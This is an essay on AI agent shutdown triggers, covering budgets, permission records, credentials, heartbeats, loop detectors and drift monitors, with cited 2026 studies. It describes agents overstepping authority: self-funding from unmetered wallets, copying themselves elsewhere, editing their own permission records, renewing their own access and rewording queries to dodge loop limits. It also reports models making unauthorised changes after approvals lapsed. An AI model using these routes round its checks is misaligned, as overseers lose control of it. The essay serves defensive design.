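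The proof requires every step to use some minimum amount of the budget. Reading a local file may use none, so an agent could do it forever. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) proves a similar bound for an agent with separate budgets for tool calls and tokens. A step may use none of one budget if it uses at least a fixed minimum of the other. The simplest safeguard is to count steps against a budget, since each step then uses exactly one unit.

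The budget also must not refill. OpenAI offers automatic recharging of prepaid balances, with an optional monthly limit, and an agent that draws on a recharging balance has no fixed budget. Monthly caps refill more slowly. A cap of $10,000 a month allows $120,000 over a year, and Google Cloud lifts a cap automatically when the next month begins. An agent stopped on 31 October could resume on 1 November without anyone deciding that it should. If someone lifts the cap manually before then, it will not trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount.

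Repairs can refill a budget of attempts in the same way. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) considers systems in which a late failure sends an earlier part of the task back to be redone, with its attempts restored. If each part has its own allowance for requesting repairs, two parts can keep sending each other back forever. A single allowance for the whole task prevents this. For example, four parts with three attempts each have 12 attempts in total without repairs, and at most 36 if the whole task is allowed two repairs.

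### Agents that earn money

Earnings are another way to refill a budget. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue E[R] over some period covers its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and recovering from failed attempts.

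Suppose an agent with $10,000 pays $0.05 per step and earns $0.04 on average. Its balance falls by about a cent per step, so it can take about a million steps instead of the 200,000 it could take with no revenue. If it earns $0.05 per step on average, its balance isn't expected to fall, so its budget no longer limits the number of steps. A run of losses could still bankrupt the agent, but a principal can't rely on that as a shutdown condition.

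There is little evidence so far that agents can support themselves for long. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts, and a benchmark on which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. The benchmark result dates from 2025, so it may understate what current agents can do. An agent would also need only one profitable niche to fund itself, even if it were bad at most jobs.

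The principal can restore the bound by counting everything the agent pays out and ignoring what it earns. A limit of $10,000 on total payments allows 200,000 steps at $0.05 each, whatever the agent earns. This works only if the agent can't pay from an unmetered account, such as a cryptocurrency wallet it controls. Paying its earnings into an account it can't spend from would remove one source of unmetered money. If the agent funds itself from its own wallet, shutting down the computer it runs on still stops it, according to Qu and colleagues, unless it can also copy itself elsewhere.

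### What spending does not measure

A budget limits how much work an agent may do but, in the words of *Agent libOS*, "does not authorize that work." On a meter, a purchase from an unapproved supplier or for the wrong project would look like any other. Lowering the limits would help little, because legitimate purchases can cost just as much.

The harm an action does often has little to do with its cost. An agent may need only one step to delete a database or email a customer list to a stranger. At $0.05, that step would use one 200,000th of the purchasing agent's budget, and either action may be impossible to undo.

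Counting effects narrows the gap somewhat. An agent limited to 20 deletions can't delete 10,000 records one at a time, but it may still delete the wrong 20, or delete the whole database in one action. If even one deletion would be too many, the principal should withdraw the agent's permission to delete rather than set a limit.

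## Setting structural triggers: permissions, credentials and place in the chain

Withdrawing an agent's permission to delete has no effect unless some component checks that permission before each deletion. Structural triggers make this kind of check by comparing a request, or the agent itself, with a record of the agent's permissions, credentials and place in the delegation chain. The comparison is easy, so most failures come from the record, which may be out of date or which the agent may be able to change.

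### The records behind six triggers

The table applies six structural triggers to the purchasing agent.

| Trigger | Record and its keeper | If the record is out of date | If the agent can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request outside the allow-list | List of approved suppliers and actions, kept by the finance manager | The agent buys from a supplier the manager removed this morning. | It adds a supplier. |
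| An expired or revoked credential | Expiry times and revocations, kept by whoever issued the credential | A revoked credential keeps working. | It extends its own access. |
| No recent signal from the controller | Time of the last signal, kept by the payment gateway | An old signal hides the controller's absence. | It enters signals that nobody sent. |
| A lost principal | Staff directory, kept by the personnel department | The agent works for someone who has left. | It names a new principal. |
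| A changed configuration | Fingerprint of the approved instructions, tools and model, kept by the deployment team | An approved update causes a false stop. | It approves its own changes. |
| Too deep a chain of delegation | Register of which agent started which, kept by the service that starts agents | The newest sub-agents are missing from the count. | It leaves sub-agents out. |

The last column shows why these records should be kept where the agent can't reach them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this rule in Portico, a program that controls which files and commands a coding agent may use. A passed test can end a permission only if Portico launched the test itself. If the agent writes that it has finished a subtask, Portico logs the statement but doesn't grant or end any permission because of it.

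The configuration trigger uses a fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, so any change to the file changes the code. The harness has to compare fingerprints at every use, because otherwise an approval can remain in force after the approved file changes. A second paper, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), lists a flaw of this type in the coding tool Cursor. After a user approved an entry for an outside tool server, the approval still applied when the entry's command changed. The fingerprint should leave out files that change in normal work, such as the agent's notes, or it will cause constant false stops.

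Limiting the depth of a chain does little to limit the number of agents. If every agent may start four sub-agents and the chain may extend three levels below the orchestrator, it can contain 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 sub-agents. The finance manager's limit of four in total is much stricter. The service that starts agents should work out depth and number from its own register, since a sub-agent could misreport its depth. Even a short chain may carry too much authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that chains of delegation lack clear mechanisms for narrowing permissions along the way.

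A lost principal is easy to overlook because everything else may still be in order. Suppose the finance manager leaves the company three hours into the task. The agent's credential remains valid, but nobody is left to answer its questions. South points out that companies can manage agents through the provisioning systems they use for accounts, so closing the manager's account could also stop the agent. Naming a deputy in advance would keep the agent from being stopped unnecessarily when the manager only changes jobs. No directory will show that a principal has stopped responding, so the only safeguard in that case is authority that lapses unless someone renews it.

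### Signals and credentials that need renewal

A controller that has crashed or lost its connection can't order a stop, so the loss of its signal has to trigger one. Suppose the controller sends a signal to the payment gateway every 30 seconds, and the gateway blocks all the agents when three signals in a row are missing. If the controller fails just after sending a signal, the agents can continue for 90 seconds. At a combined $1,000 a minute, the purchasing agent and its four sub-agents could spend $1,500 in that time.

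Blocking them after a single missed signal would reduce this to $500 but cause many more false stops. If 1% of signals are lost at random, about 29 of the 2,880 signals in 24 hours will go missing, but three in a row will go missing in only about one in 350 24-hour runs. Real losses tend to cluster, because a network fault usually blocks several signals at once, so false stops after three missed signals would be more common than this estimate.

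A credential that needs regular renewal has the same effect without a separate signal. The controller issues a credential that lasts a few minutes and replaces it only while the agent is allowed to continue. If the controller disappears, suppliers refuse the agent's requests once the last credential expires, even if the harness has failed too.

South notes that long tasks may outlive their first access token and so need a secure way to refresh it. If the agent can renew its own access automatically, the token's expiry no longer works as a shutdown trigger. The issuer should check before each renewal that the principal's grant is still in force.

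The best lifetime for a credential depends on how quickly the agent uses it. Santos-Grueiro measured this in *Temporary Authority* with permits that each allowed one change. When 16 workers shared one process, a typical permit took 342 milliseconds to reach the service that would make the change, so almost no 100-millisecond permits were usable. On cloud machines with a separate process for each worker, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and about 96% of the 100-millisecond permits arrived in time.

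A longer lifetime means that a permit can outlast the approval behind it. If a permit lasts for time τ and every clock is accurate to within ε, Santos-Grueiro proves that the service can accept it no later than

τ + 2ε

after its issue. For a permit lasting one second and clocks accurate to 10 milliseconds, this is 1.02 seconds. A five-minute credential would let the five purchasing agents spend up to $5,000 after the manager revoked their approval, unless suppliers also checked for revocations.

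### Judging each request in standard form

An allow-list works only if the check recognises a request however the agent words it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) proposes a checkpoint between agents and their tools that first puts every request into a standard form. One agent might write "Deploy the payments service to production", while another sends a structured command to release "payments" to "prod". Faramesh discards any explanation the agent gives, replaces synonyms, fills in defaults and puts the fields in a fixed order. Both requests then have the same operation, resource and parameters, so they have the same fingerprint.

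Faramesh then applies a fixed decision function:

B(A, P, S) → permit, defer or deny

A is the request in standard form, P is the policy, and S is the current state of the system, such as the total spent so far. If the finance manager requires approval for purchases above $1,000, a request to spend $1,200 is deferred. The manager's approval changes S rather than releasing the payment directly. Faramesh then evaluates the request again, and would still deny it if the supplier had been removed from the list in the meantime.

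A permit applies only to the request with the matching fingerprint. It can expire or be limited to a single use, and an operator can revoke it before the tool acts on it. The tool must reject any request without a valid permit. If the checkpoint crashes or times out, the default is to deny the request.

Fatmi briefly sketches proofs of two claims about converting requests to a standard form before judging them. The first is that equivalent requests get the same decision under the same policy and state. The second is that judging an old request again under a new policy gives the decision it would have received in live operation. Both follow almost directly from the assumption that the conversion always gives equivalent requests the same form, which is the hard part in practice. The more important guarantee, that no unauthorised action executes, assumes complete mediation, meaning that every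 action with an outside effect passes through the check.

Fatmi tested the design on one computer, where the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds and all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed. But the paper also reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, which by its own formula means that about seven in 10,000 attempts executed without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the tests, but a checkpoint that nothing can bypass should have blocked those too.

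Fatmi concedes that Faramesh can't determine whether the agent's intent is correct, resolve a vague instruction, or account for a tool's hidden side effects. Like a spending meter, it could therefore let through a purchase for the wrong project. Adding a field for the project would help only if someone other than the agent filled it in.

### Approvals that no longer cover the action

Checking for an approval can also fail when the approval is genuine. *Temporary Authority* examines 17 published flaws, all since repaired, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen didn't show. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting a script the user had approved. Thirteen of the 17 flaws come from one product, so the sample doesn't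 show how common such failures are.

A trigger can give the wrong answer even when every record it checks is up to date. Suppose the finance manager approves a purchase at a quoted price of $1,500. The supplier raises the quote to $1,900, and the manager approves the new price but then withdraws that second approval. The first approval is still live and the new quote is current, so a trigger that checks these two facts separately will find no problem, even though nobody currently approves paying $1,900.

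The correct test requires a single approval that meets every condition:

∃ approval ∀ conditions, not ∀ conditions ∃ approval

Santos-Grueiro's CommitGate applies this test using signed statements from whoever keeps each record. The service making the change repeats the check in the same indivisible step as the change, so a revocation can't happen between them. In one set of tests, this blocked all 12 unauthorised changes and allowed all 12 authorised ones. A recheck of only the item to be changed, made just before the change, let nine of the 12 unauthorised changes through.

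Telling the agent about a revocation helps, but not reliably enough to replace the check. Santos-Grueiro had five models carry out tasks under instructions that allowed a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. Without a notice, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made an unauthorised change in 30 of 36 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 25. With a notice, Sonnet 5.5 made none and GPT-5.6 Sol made one, but a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, still made 10. The agents could not have discovered some of the changes to approvals or conditions without a notice, so the higher figures don't show that the models ignored what they knew. When the agents could look up the current status instead of receiving a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol usually did so and made two unauthorised changes, while Sonnet 5.5 made 22.

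### Permissions that outlive their task

Permissions often stay in force after the work that justified them has ended, because nobody revokes them. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight coding agents in production use and found that approvals can carry over into later tasks and sessions.

Portico is designed to end such permissions automatically. In one example, a coding agent adding a timeout setting to a program needs one file throughout and a second file for only part of the work. A contract written beforehand lists both files and the events that end access to the second one. When the agent requests the second file, Portico issues a handle, a code that stands for permission to use that file in a particular way. Once the relevant tests pass, Portico removes the handle from the agent's options and rejects any attempt to reuse it. Even if the agent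 still has the file's name, it needs a new grant to open the file.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with an otherwise identical system that never withdrew permissions. In ten runs, both systems completed the task and made the same decisions until Portico withdrew the permission. After that, Portico rejected all ten attempts to reuse the old permission, while the other system allowed all ten. In six scripted tests, Portico blocked every attempt to use an old permission to write to a file, while the other system blocked none. These tests confirm that withdrawal works as designed, but they don't measure how often an agent would try to reuse a permission in ordinary work.

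Withdrawing permissions also prevented some legitimate work. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under Portico and 180 under a fixed allow-list. In another comparison on real software projects, they completed 31 of 42 runs under Portico and all 42 when permissions never ended. Some contracts withdrew access too early or provided no trusted way to restore it. An unfinished task is easier to notice than a permission that lasts too long, which may go undetected until an agent misuses it. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts take to write, which could matter a great deal for short tasks.

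### Refusing one action or stopping the agent

Refusing an unauthorized action blocks it while letting the agent continue with permitted work. In one of the CommitGate experiments, three leading models lost, without being told, their approval to publish software to the live system. After the refusal, they followed their instructions and published it to a test system under a separate approval in 11 of 12 runs, and stopped in the other. A rule to stop the agent at the first refusal would have prevented those 11 useful results.

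A request outside the allow-list should at first be refused, as should an attempt to start more sub-agents than allowed. The agent should be stopped if it loses its principal, its controller stops responding, or its configuration is changed without approval, because each of these problems affects everything it does next. If a credential expires, the agent can wait for a renewal, but it should stop if the principal has withdrawn the whole grant.

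Refusals also come too late for an action already under way. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated robots whose conditions changed while they were acting, a problem that checks made only beforehand couldn't address. With monitoring during the action, the share of unsafe actions that continued fell from 100% to 22.2%.

The number of refusals that should stop an agent depends on how many it would receive while staying within its authority. Suppose outdated records cause 2% of legitimate requests to be refused, independently of each other, and a run contains 100 such requests. Stopping the agent at the fifth refusal would then wrongly stop about one run in 20, and stopping it at the seventh would wrongly stop about one in 250. Agents that briefly overstep can also finish useful work. In one test of Portico, the five runs that completed their task included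 ten refusals in total.

A higher limit gives an agent more chances to find a route that the check doesn't cover. The principal can reduce this risk by counting refusals separately by cause. Refusals for outdated prices might have a limit of seven, while a single attempt to edit the allow-list could be enough to stop the agent, since buying cloud capacity never requires that change. A deferred request shouldn't count, because the principal wants the agent to ask for approval.

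The refusal count, like a budget, should cover the whole task, including every sub-agent. If the purchasing agent and its four sub-agents each had a separate limit of seven, each could receive six refusals, 30 in total, without triggering a stop.

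## Setting behavioural triggers: loops, drift and alarms

An agent can exceed its authority without passing a spending limit or having a request refused. The purchasing agent could buy $1,800 of capacity from an approved supplier, within its time and spending limits, and use it for another project. Behavioural triggers are meant for cases like this, but they depend on inferring from the agent's conduct that it has exceeded its authority.

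Such an inference can easily be wrong. If the agent places an order in the 25th hour, the time alone shows the breach. But a sudden burst of price searches could mean that the agent is collecting data for somebody else, or only that a supplier has changed its price list. A trigger that treats every burst as a breach will raise false alarms, and one that ignores bursts will miss some breaches. Other breaches, such as the $1,800 purchase, look ordinary, so even a perfect detector of unusual conduct would miss them.

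### Fixed limits on activity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) specifies unusually concrete triggers for freezing an agent. In its proposed system, agents with different owners work together under rules stored on a public blockchain. A component called the Guardian freezes an agent when it passes any of three limits, which the people overseeing the system can adjust within a set range.

| What the Guardian measures | Default limit | Permitted range |
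|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the agent's usual output | 2 standard deviations | 1 to 5 |
| Tool calls by one agent on one task | 40 | 5 to 200 |
| Messages on one task | 120 | 10 to 500 |

A freeze halts the agent at once and preserves its memory for a person to examine. If the same agent is frozen several times within 20 minutes, the whole job stops. The number of freezes needed ranges from three to six and rises with the agent's reputation. According to the pseudocode, the Guardian counts freezes separately for each agent, so five agents could each be frozen twice without stopping the job.

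The limits on calls and messages are economic triggers in form, and the counts are exact. But the limits rest on the uncertain assumption that an agent making its 41st call has probably gone wrong. If the purchasing agent compared three suppliers' prices for 15 types of server, it would need 45 calls, and the Guardian would freeze it in the middle of legitimate work.

As of the April 2026 version of their paper, Ruan and Zhang hadn't tested these limits. The main experiments were still in progress, and small pilot studies had checked only that the simulated economy worked. The planned experiments will record how often the Guardian flags a task, but that rate alone can't show whether the limits are well chosen, because it includes both correct and false alarms.

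### Deviation from a baseline

The limit of two standard deviations is relative to each agent's usual output. The Guardian converts each output into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and measures its distance from the average for the agent's last 20 completed tasks. The agent is frozen only if two scorers from different companies both find a large deviation.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* applies the same idea to response times. In its example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and the limit is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, from that norm. A rise to 280 milliseconds alerts the agent's owner, but a rise to 230 would not, as the paper points out. Even a real slowdown is weak evidence that the agent has exceeded its authority, since a congested network would also slow it.

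A narrower limit catches smaller changes but causes more false alarms. If an agent's scores follow a normal distribution, about one in 44 will be more than two standard deviations above average by chance, and about one in 740 will be more than three above. In a task with eight independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 17% with the two-deviation limit and 1% with the three-deviation limit. Requiring two scorers to agree would reduce the 17% to less than 1% if their errors were independent, but both score the same output and may well flag the same harmless sentence.

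*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025), a study of groups of robots, warns that if a detector labels a robot abnormal after one unusual action, the chance of that label grows with every action the robot takes. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per action, 63% of normal runs with 100 independent actions would contain at least one alarm. Waiting for five unusual actions would reduce this to about 0.3%, but a harmful agent could then take four unusual actions without triggering an alarm.

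A baseline made from the agent's own recent work can also miss errors the agent makes consistently. Ruan and Zhang describe the limit as measuring deviation from the agent's mandate, but their formula compares the agent only with its own past outputs. If the purchasing agent has bought capacity for the wrong project in each of its last 20 tasks, doing so again counts as normal, and buying for the right project might set off the alarm.

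A trigger that compares each output with the average of the last 20 tasks can also miss slow changes. An agent that drifts by 0.02 standard deviations per task will have moved 10 standard deviations from its starting point after 500 tasks. But the average moves too, so each new output will typically be only about 0.2 standard deviations away from it, and the trigger will fire hardly more often than it would for an agent that wasn't drifting.

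Keeping the baseline fixed solves this problem. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a framework for overseeing robots, compares a system's behaviour with the range approved at its certification, however long ago that was. The disadvantage is that a system may depart from its baseline because its environment has changed. If cloud prices double, a purchasing agent will behave differently while still doing its job properly. *ARC-2* therefore measures changes in the environment separately. When the environment has changed too much, it calls for a new certification instead of restrictions on the system, because the old baseline no longer shows whether the system is behaving correctly.

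### Loops in which every call succeeds

Operators of online services often use circuit breakers, which cut off a component after too many errors. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) explains why these don't work well for agents. It analyses 147 recorded incidents on a platform where agents write, test and repair software. In one, an agent that was supposed to verify other agents' work made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes, until a person ended the run. Every call succeeded, so a breaker that counts errors would not have tripped.

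Shaikh and colleagues judged that agents on the platform failed mainly by carrying out one successful action after another without changing the outcome. They do not say how many incidents were of this kind, and they warn against inferring frequencies from their records, which favour failures that somebody found interesting enough to write down. All the incidents come from one platform, and the team that built it diagnosed them.

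The platform now stops an agent after four identical tool calls, or after four turns in which it neither learns nor changes anything. The 54-call loop ran at about five calls a minute, so the limit on identical calls would have ended it in under a minute, and AgentCity's limit of 40 calls would have ended it in about eight minutes. A budget is a useful second defence, but this platform had set the agent's step budget by the size of the job, which left plenty of steps for a loop to use.

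Defining "identical" takes some care. When an agent reread a file to check its own changes, an earlier version of the platform's detector counted this as aimless. The current version compares contents, so rereading a file counts as progress if the file has changed. For the purchasing agent, repeating a price search would count as progress if the price had changed.

This rule can still stop an agent that is working correctly or miss one that is stuck. An agent that asks a supplier every minute whether an order has been confirmed may receive the same answer four times while working correctly. If a supplier's page displays the current time, it will differ at every visit, so an agent could load it forever without triggering the detector. An agent that rewords its query each time would also avoid the limit on identical calls, although the limit on turns without progress might still catch it.

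An agent can also be stuck without exceeding its authority. If it repeats a permitted search 54 times, it may still have followed every term of its instructions. Stopping it would then be a false stop as defined here, even if the principal is glad of it. The principal can avoid this by adding a limit to the agent's authority, for example that it may repeat a search at most three times unless the answer changes or it is waiting for a confirmation.

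### Alarms that stop useful work

A loop detector needs a measure that changes when the agent makes progress. When a repair failed on Shaikh and colleagues' platform, the detector compared the name of the failed check with the name recorded in the previous round. The name was the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none, so the detector marked every repair of this type as stalled in its third round.

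In one run, all six components of a program were completed, but only three were left at the end. The agent had taken the most advanced component from a crash to five failing tests and then to two, both of which needed only one missing entry, before the detector stopped it. The fix was to make the detector ignore evidence that is bound to stay constant. Shaikh and colleagues then replayed two cases and confirmed that the system let a repair that was making progress continue and still stopped one that was stuck.

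The agent isn't always the cause of a loop either. In 12 incidents, the platform's own checks rejected correct work. The agent tried to comply, was rejected again and kept producing the same evidence until its budget ran out. In the worst of these incidents, it spent 107 turns without a single accepted change because a mistaken diagnosis had barred it from even reading the file that contained the fault. A loop alarm would correctly detect the lack of progress, but restarting or replacing the agent would not help.

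Whenever it starts, the platform now tests 13 of its checks on work already confirmed to be correct, and it does not run if any check rejects that work. This takes about 36 milliseconds. Shaikh and colleagues also deliberately reintroduce faults and delete any check that never detects one. Someone writing behavioural triggers can test them the same way with two sets of recorded runs, one in which the trigger should fire and one in which it shouldn't.

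An alarm also does not have to end a run immediately. In one successful run of almost five hours, the detector reported a stall 23 times. The platform gave some stalled components another round with a stronger model, and the work eventually passed all 21 required checks. A rule to stop at the first stall would have prevented that success, although a single run can't show how often continuing after a stall works.

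### Emotion scores and model judges

A monitor can try to judge whether an agent is in trouble instead of counting repetitions. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) tested several ways of doing this on recorded runs of coding agents. One used a program that models 18 emotions. The program read each of the agent's actions, estimated how a human developer acting that way would feel, and called for a pause when frustration reached 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similar triggers used confusion or the combined score for several negative emotions.

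In all five runs tested, which lasted 28 to 59 actions, frustration passed 0.7 between the 12th and 21st action and stayed high until the end. The alarm was on for 39% to 83% of actions, depending on the run and the trigger, so it gave almost no indication of when to step in.

Modgil first attributed this to the agents, saying they showed no sign of recovering from difficulties, but a later correction withdrew that explanation. The program's rules could add frustration but never remove it, and the gradual decay that should have reduced it never ran. None of the 221 signals the program recorded in the five runs lowered any emotion, although the agents used language suggesting recovery in 21 of 218 steps. The firing rates still stand, but they result from how the monitor was built. Any score that only goes up will pass its threshold in a long enough run, including one that adds up suspicious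 actions and never subtracts for good ones.

Modgil also had three language models judge, for each of the 56 actions in one run, whether the agent should pause, reconsider its approach or clarify something. The models were given either the agent's last three thoughts or the whole run so far. GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, never flagged an action. The full GPT-5.4 almost never did with the short history, but with the whole run it flagged between 14% and 32% of actions, depending on the type of intervention. Claude flagged between 7% and 32% and, contrary to the paper's summary, did so with the short history too.

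Few of these alarms matched the actions that a human annotator had marked. Modgil measured the match with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of marked actions that were caught, and is 1 for a perfect match. The highest score in the table of results was 0.22, though the abstract mentions scores up to 0.40. The results also varied between identically configured sweeps, with Claude telling the agent to reconsider 6 times in one and 13 times in another. GPT-5.4 cost about $0.04 per judgement, so asking it one question about every step would nearly double the cost of an agent that spends $0.05 a step.

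The human judgements were no more reliable. Three annotators used the same written criteria on the same run and flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions. They never all flagged the same action. Their overall agreement was 0.047, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's low score against one annotator may therefore be due as much to the annotator as to the model.

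Eide and Holt sensibly suggest that a system shouldn't be certified on a quality unless trained raters' agreement on it reaches at least 0.70. If agreement is lower, the system's operator has to provide something firmer, such as human supervision. The best agreement between any two of Modgil's annotators was 0.35, on a similar scale.

These results come from a single labelled run, in which the agent eventually fixed the bug. The annotators judged whether the agent needed help, which is a vaguer question than whether it had exceeded its authority. A judge with a written statement of the purchasing agent's authority could answer narrower questions, such as whether the capacity the agent just bought is running another project's work. Modgil's experiment didn't test such a judge, which would still need evidence beyond the agent's own account because, according to research Modgil cites, phrases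 that merely resemble careful reasoning can sway a model's verdict.

### Combining several signals

Stopping an agent only when several signals agree reduces the reliance on single signals, which are unreliable, but it can miss the sudden failure of one subsystem. Eide and Holt consider a rule for detecting what they call a behavioural spiral. It fires only if a robot's deviation from its baseline is large, is growing quickly and affects several subsystems together. A robot that suddenly lost the ability to recognise people would be dangerous straight away, but the rule would never fire if its other subsystems worked normally.

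Their remedy is to keep this rule as one of four layers, so that a severe failure can trigger a response by itself. The table applies the layers to the purchasing agent.

| Layer | When it fires | Response | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | On any single breach | Immediate transition to a safe state | It tries to edit the list of approved suppliers. |
| Critical deviation | When any one measure is extreme | Narrower authority and a new evaluation | It makes purchases at ten times its usual rate. |
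| Spiral | When deviations are large, growing and linked | Narrower authority at first, then suspension or revocation | Its spending, refusals and repeated searches all rise quickly together. |
| Weighted score | When a total across all measures is too high | Closer monitoring or more human oversight | Several measures are slightly above normal. |

The framework is untested. Eide and Holt wrote it for robots, have no data for setting the thresholds, and acknowledge that they can't say how often any layer would miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The argument for separate layers doesn't depend on such data, though, because a trigger that requires three signals will miss a breach that produces only one, wherever the thresholds are set.

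The stricter rule is still attractive because it can prevent most false stops while catching most breaches. Suppose three independent signals each detect 95% of breaches and raise a false alarm in 1% of authorised runs. Stopping the agent when any of them fires would catch nearly every breach but wrongly stop about 3% of authorised runs. Requiring all three would reduce false stops to one in a million authorised runs and still catch 86% of breaches. Both advantages depend on the signals being independent. A busy day can raise spending, calls and messages together, which makes false alarms coincide, and a breach that affects only one signal will escape the stricter rule.

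### How many alarms are real

Breaches may be rarer than the one run in 1,000 assumed earlier, which makes an even larger share of alarms false. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 runs contain a breach, and that the trigger detects 95% of breaches and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will correctly flag 9.5 runs on average. It will also flag 1% of the 99,990 runs without a breach, or about 1,000. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

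9.5 / (9.5 + 999.9) ≈ 1/106

so about 105 of every 106 alarms are false. If each takes five minutes to check, whoever answers them will spend 84 hours finding nine or ten breaches.

Even detecting every breach would hardly change this, since only one alarm in 101 would be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help far more, making about one alarm in 12 real. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about one false alarm in 10,500 authorised runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 32,000 authorised runs without a false alarm.

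The 1% in this example applies to whole runs. A supplier of monitoring software may instead quote a rate per action, and the same percentage is then much worse for an agent that takes hundreds of actions per run. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common breaches are. If half the test runs contained a breach, 99 of every 100 alarms from this trigger would be real, but that share would be much lower in ordinary use, where breaches are rarer.

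A second check can remove many false alarms. If it has the same accuracy and examines only the flagged runs, it will confirm about nine of the 9.5 breaches and about ten of the 1,000 false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining alarms will be real. This assumes its errors are independent of the first trigger's. A second language model reading the same log might repeat many of the same mistakes. But a check of which project's work is running on the new servers would draw on different evidence.

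Eide and Holt argue that triggers whose alarms are usually false should set off only mildly disruptive responses. Closer monitoring of 1,000 innocent runs may cause little disruption, but halting them all could do more harm than the ten breaches would. The response must also come early enough to prevent a breach. If the purchasing agent is about to place a non-refundable order, closer monitoring would only record the purchase, whereas holding the payment for a few minutes would leave time for a second check.

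## Finding the failures that the triggers miss

A principal can look for gaps by checking each way of exceeding authority against each family of trigger. The table does this for the purchasing agent, using the breaches in the earlier checklist and four more patterns that are hard to detect. "Yes" means that a trigger of that family can fire before the commit point if its records are up to date.

| What the agent does | Economic | Structural | Behavioural |
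|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action: it cancels capacity that the project already rents. | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Forbidden supplier: it buys $900 of capacity from a fourth supplier. | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Too much: it makes a single purchase of $2,400. | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Too long: it places a $500 order in the 25th hour. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unauthorised delegation: it starts a fifth sub-agent. | No | Yes | Perhaps |
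| Shared total: four sub-agents spend $10,400 between them. | Only with a shared ledger or a divided budget | No | No |
| Wrong purpose: it buys $1,800 of capacity for another project. | No | No | Only with evidence of how the capacity is used |
| Slow change: it buys 1% more in each task than in the one before. | No | No | Only with a fixed baseline |
| Fast irreversible act: it emails the project's usage records to a supplier. | No | Only if it checks the attachment before sending | Usually too late |
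| Failure to act: it lets the current rental lapse without replacing it. | Only as a deadline alert | No | Perhaps |
| Passed-on error: three sub-agents buy unneeded servers because a fourth misreported the requirements. | Only if the total passes $10,000 | No | Unlikely, because the agents agree |

The first five rows each have a dependable trigger. The failures in the other six need special arrangements, and more triggers of the same kind won't catch them. A fourth spending limit, for instance, would not reveal a purchase for the wrong project.

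### Why six rows are weak

Since a purchase for another project looks legitimate until the servers are in use, the manager could have suppliers deliver all capacity to an account that only the intended project can use. To misuse the capacity, the agent would then have to give the other project access, which an allow-list can block. This works less well for information. If the agent reads the project's usage records to plan its purchases, controlling access to the records won't prevent it from applying that information to a later task.

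A shared ledger prevents agents from jointly exceeding a total, but only for quantities that somebody thought to meter. Suppose each of the five agents may send a supplier 20 emails. Together they can send 100, and if the manager never set a total, it is unclear whether the hundredth email exceeds their authority. The manager should multiply each per-agent limit by the largest number of agents allowed and decide whether the result is acceptable.

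Slow change matters when the manager uses the agent repeatedly. If the agent buys $900 of capacity in the first task and 1% more in each task after that, it will be buying about twice as much after 70 tasks and still be below the $2,000 limit. The growth would hardly show against a moving baseline. Comparing each order with the project's current requirements would reveal the excess without treating growth in the project's needs as drift.

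The usage records are a different problem. The agent has permission to read them and to write to approved suppliers, but the manager never allowed it to send the records to a supplier. If it attached them to a request for a quote, a check of the recipient would let the email through. A monitor that reads the log a minute later would detect the disclosure but couldn't undo it. To prevent this, the harness would have to hold every email with an attachment until it had checked the contents, which would also delay legitimate requests.

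An agent does not exceed its authority by doing nothing. If the project's rental lapses as a result and its website goes down, the run is outside V, so even a complete set of triggers need not fire. If one did fire, stopping the agent would only prolong the inaction, so the manager needs an alert instead. For example, the harness could notify the manager if no supplier has confirmed an order by the 20th hour, leaving four hours to buy the capacity another way.

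### Errors that pass from agent to agent

A single mistake can lead a whole group of agents beyond its authority, even though most of them only act on what the others report. To test how far one error spreads, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, gave one agent instructions containing an outdated notice about moving a data source, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of six widely used frameworks, every agent did, even in some groups that included an agent assigned to review the work.

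In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, the error reached every agent when it started with the central one. When it started with a worker, it reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

Xie and colleagues model the spread in rounds. If each agent that holds the error has probability β of passing it to an agent that reads its messages, an agent that reads messages from k of them adopts the error with probability

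1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

In groups where all agents communicate, the best fit to the experiments was β = 0.37, which means an agent has a 37% chance of adopting an error from one source and an 84% chance when four sources repeat it. Repeating the error has the same effect as confirming it, even though every copy comes from the same mistake.

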